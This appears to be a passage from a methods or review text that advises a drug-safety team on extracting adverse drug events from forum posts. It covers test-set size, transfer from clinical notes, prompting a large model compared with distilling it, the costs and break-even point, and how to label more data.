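Suppose a drug-safety team has an ADE model trained on clinical notes and wants to process a stream of forum posts. The team first writes its own rules for boundaries, lists and severity words, then labels 150 posts by those rules. It sets aside 100 as a test set and keeps 50 as demonstrations.

If the posts resemble those in CADECv2, the 100 test posts will contain about 660 ADEs. For a model that finds half of them, the standard error of recall is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 660), or about 2 points. The real uncertainty is larger because mentions in the same post are not independent, but 100 posts are easily enough to tell a score of 10 from one of 50. A much smaller sample can give a misleading score. Vedula and colleagues used only five notes to choose their symptom teacher from 31 combinations, and it scored 80 on those notes but 73 on the test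 notes.

The team then scores its existing model on the 100 posts. Judging by MultiADE, it should expect an F1 of 12 or less. It can use the sample to estimate how often ADEs occur in posts and adjust the model's odds to match, which requires no training. It should also test a model trained on CADECv2, which is free to download, because models transfer much better from one corpus of posts to another than from notes to posts.

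The next option is a large language model with the written rules and the 50 demonstrations in its prompt. Published scores are a poor guide to how well it will do. GPT-4 found only 41% of the drug effects that people described on Reddit (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform*), but newer models may do much better.

If the prompted model is accurate enough, the choice between prompting and distilling depends on how many texts there are to process. The table uses $0.018 per text for the large model (Weng and colleagues) and $0.000187 for a small one (Vedula and colleagues). Both prices come from work on hospital text and exclude staff time and the small cost of training.

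| Method | Posts labelled by people | Posts labelled by the large model for training | Computing cost for a million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the large model | 150 | None | $18,000 |
| Distil it into a small model | 150 | 20,000 | $550 |
| Fine-tune on human labels | About 1,000 | None | $190 |

For 10,000 posts, prompting costs $180 and building a student isn't worth the trouble. In general, if the large model labels m posts for training, the student becomes cheaper after n posts, where

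0.018n = 0.018m + 0.000187n

so n is about 1.01m. The student pays for its labels after roughly as many posts as the large model labelled. If setting it up also takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, the break-even point moves up by about 112,000 posts. The team should still score the student on the 100 test posts, since Vedula and colleagues' student lost 5 points on symptoms.

If neither the prompted model nor the CADECv2 model is accurate enough, the team should label more posts. Assuming five minutes per post, 900 more would take 75 hours. The team can label them in batches of about 100, retrain after each batch, and stop when another batch no longer raises the score on the test posts. The large model can speed this up by labelling each batch first, but annotators who correct a draft tend to keep the model's usual choices, so they should label the test posts from scratch.
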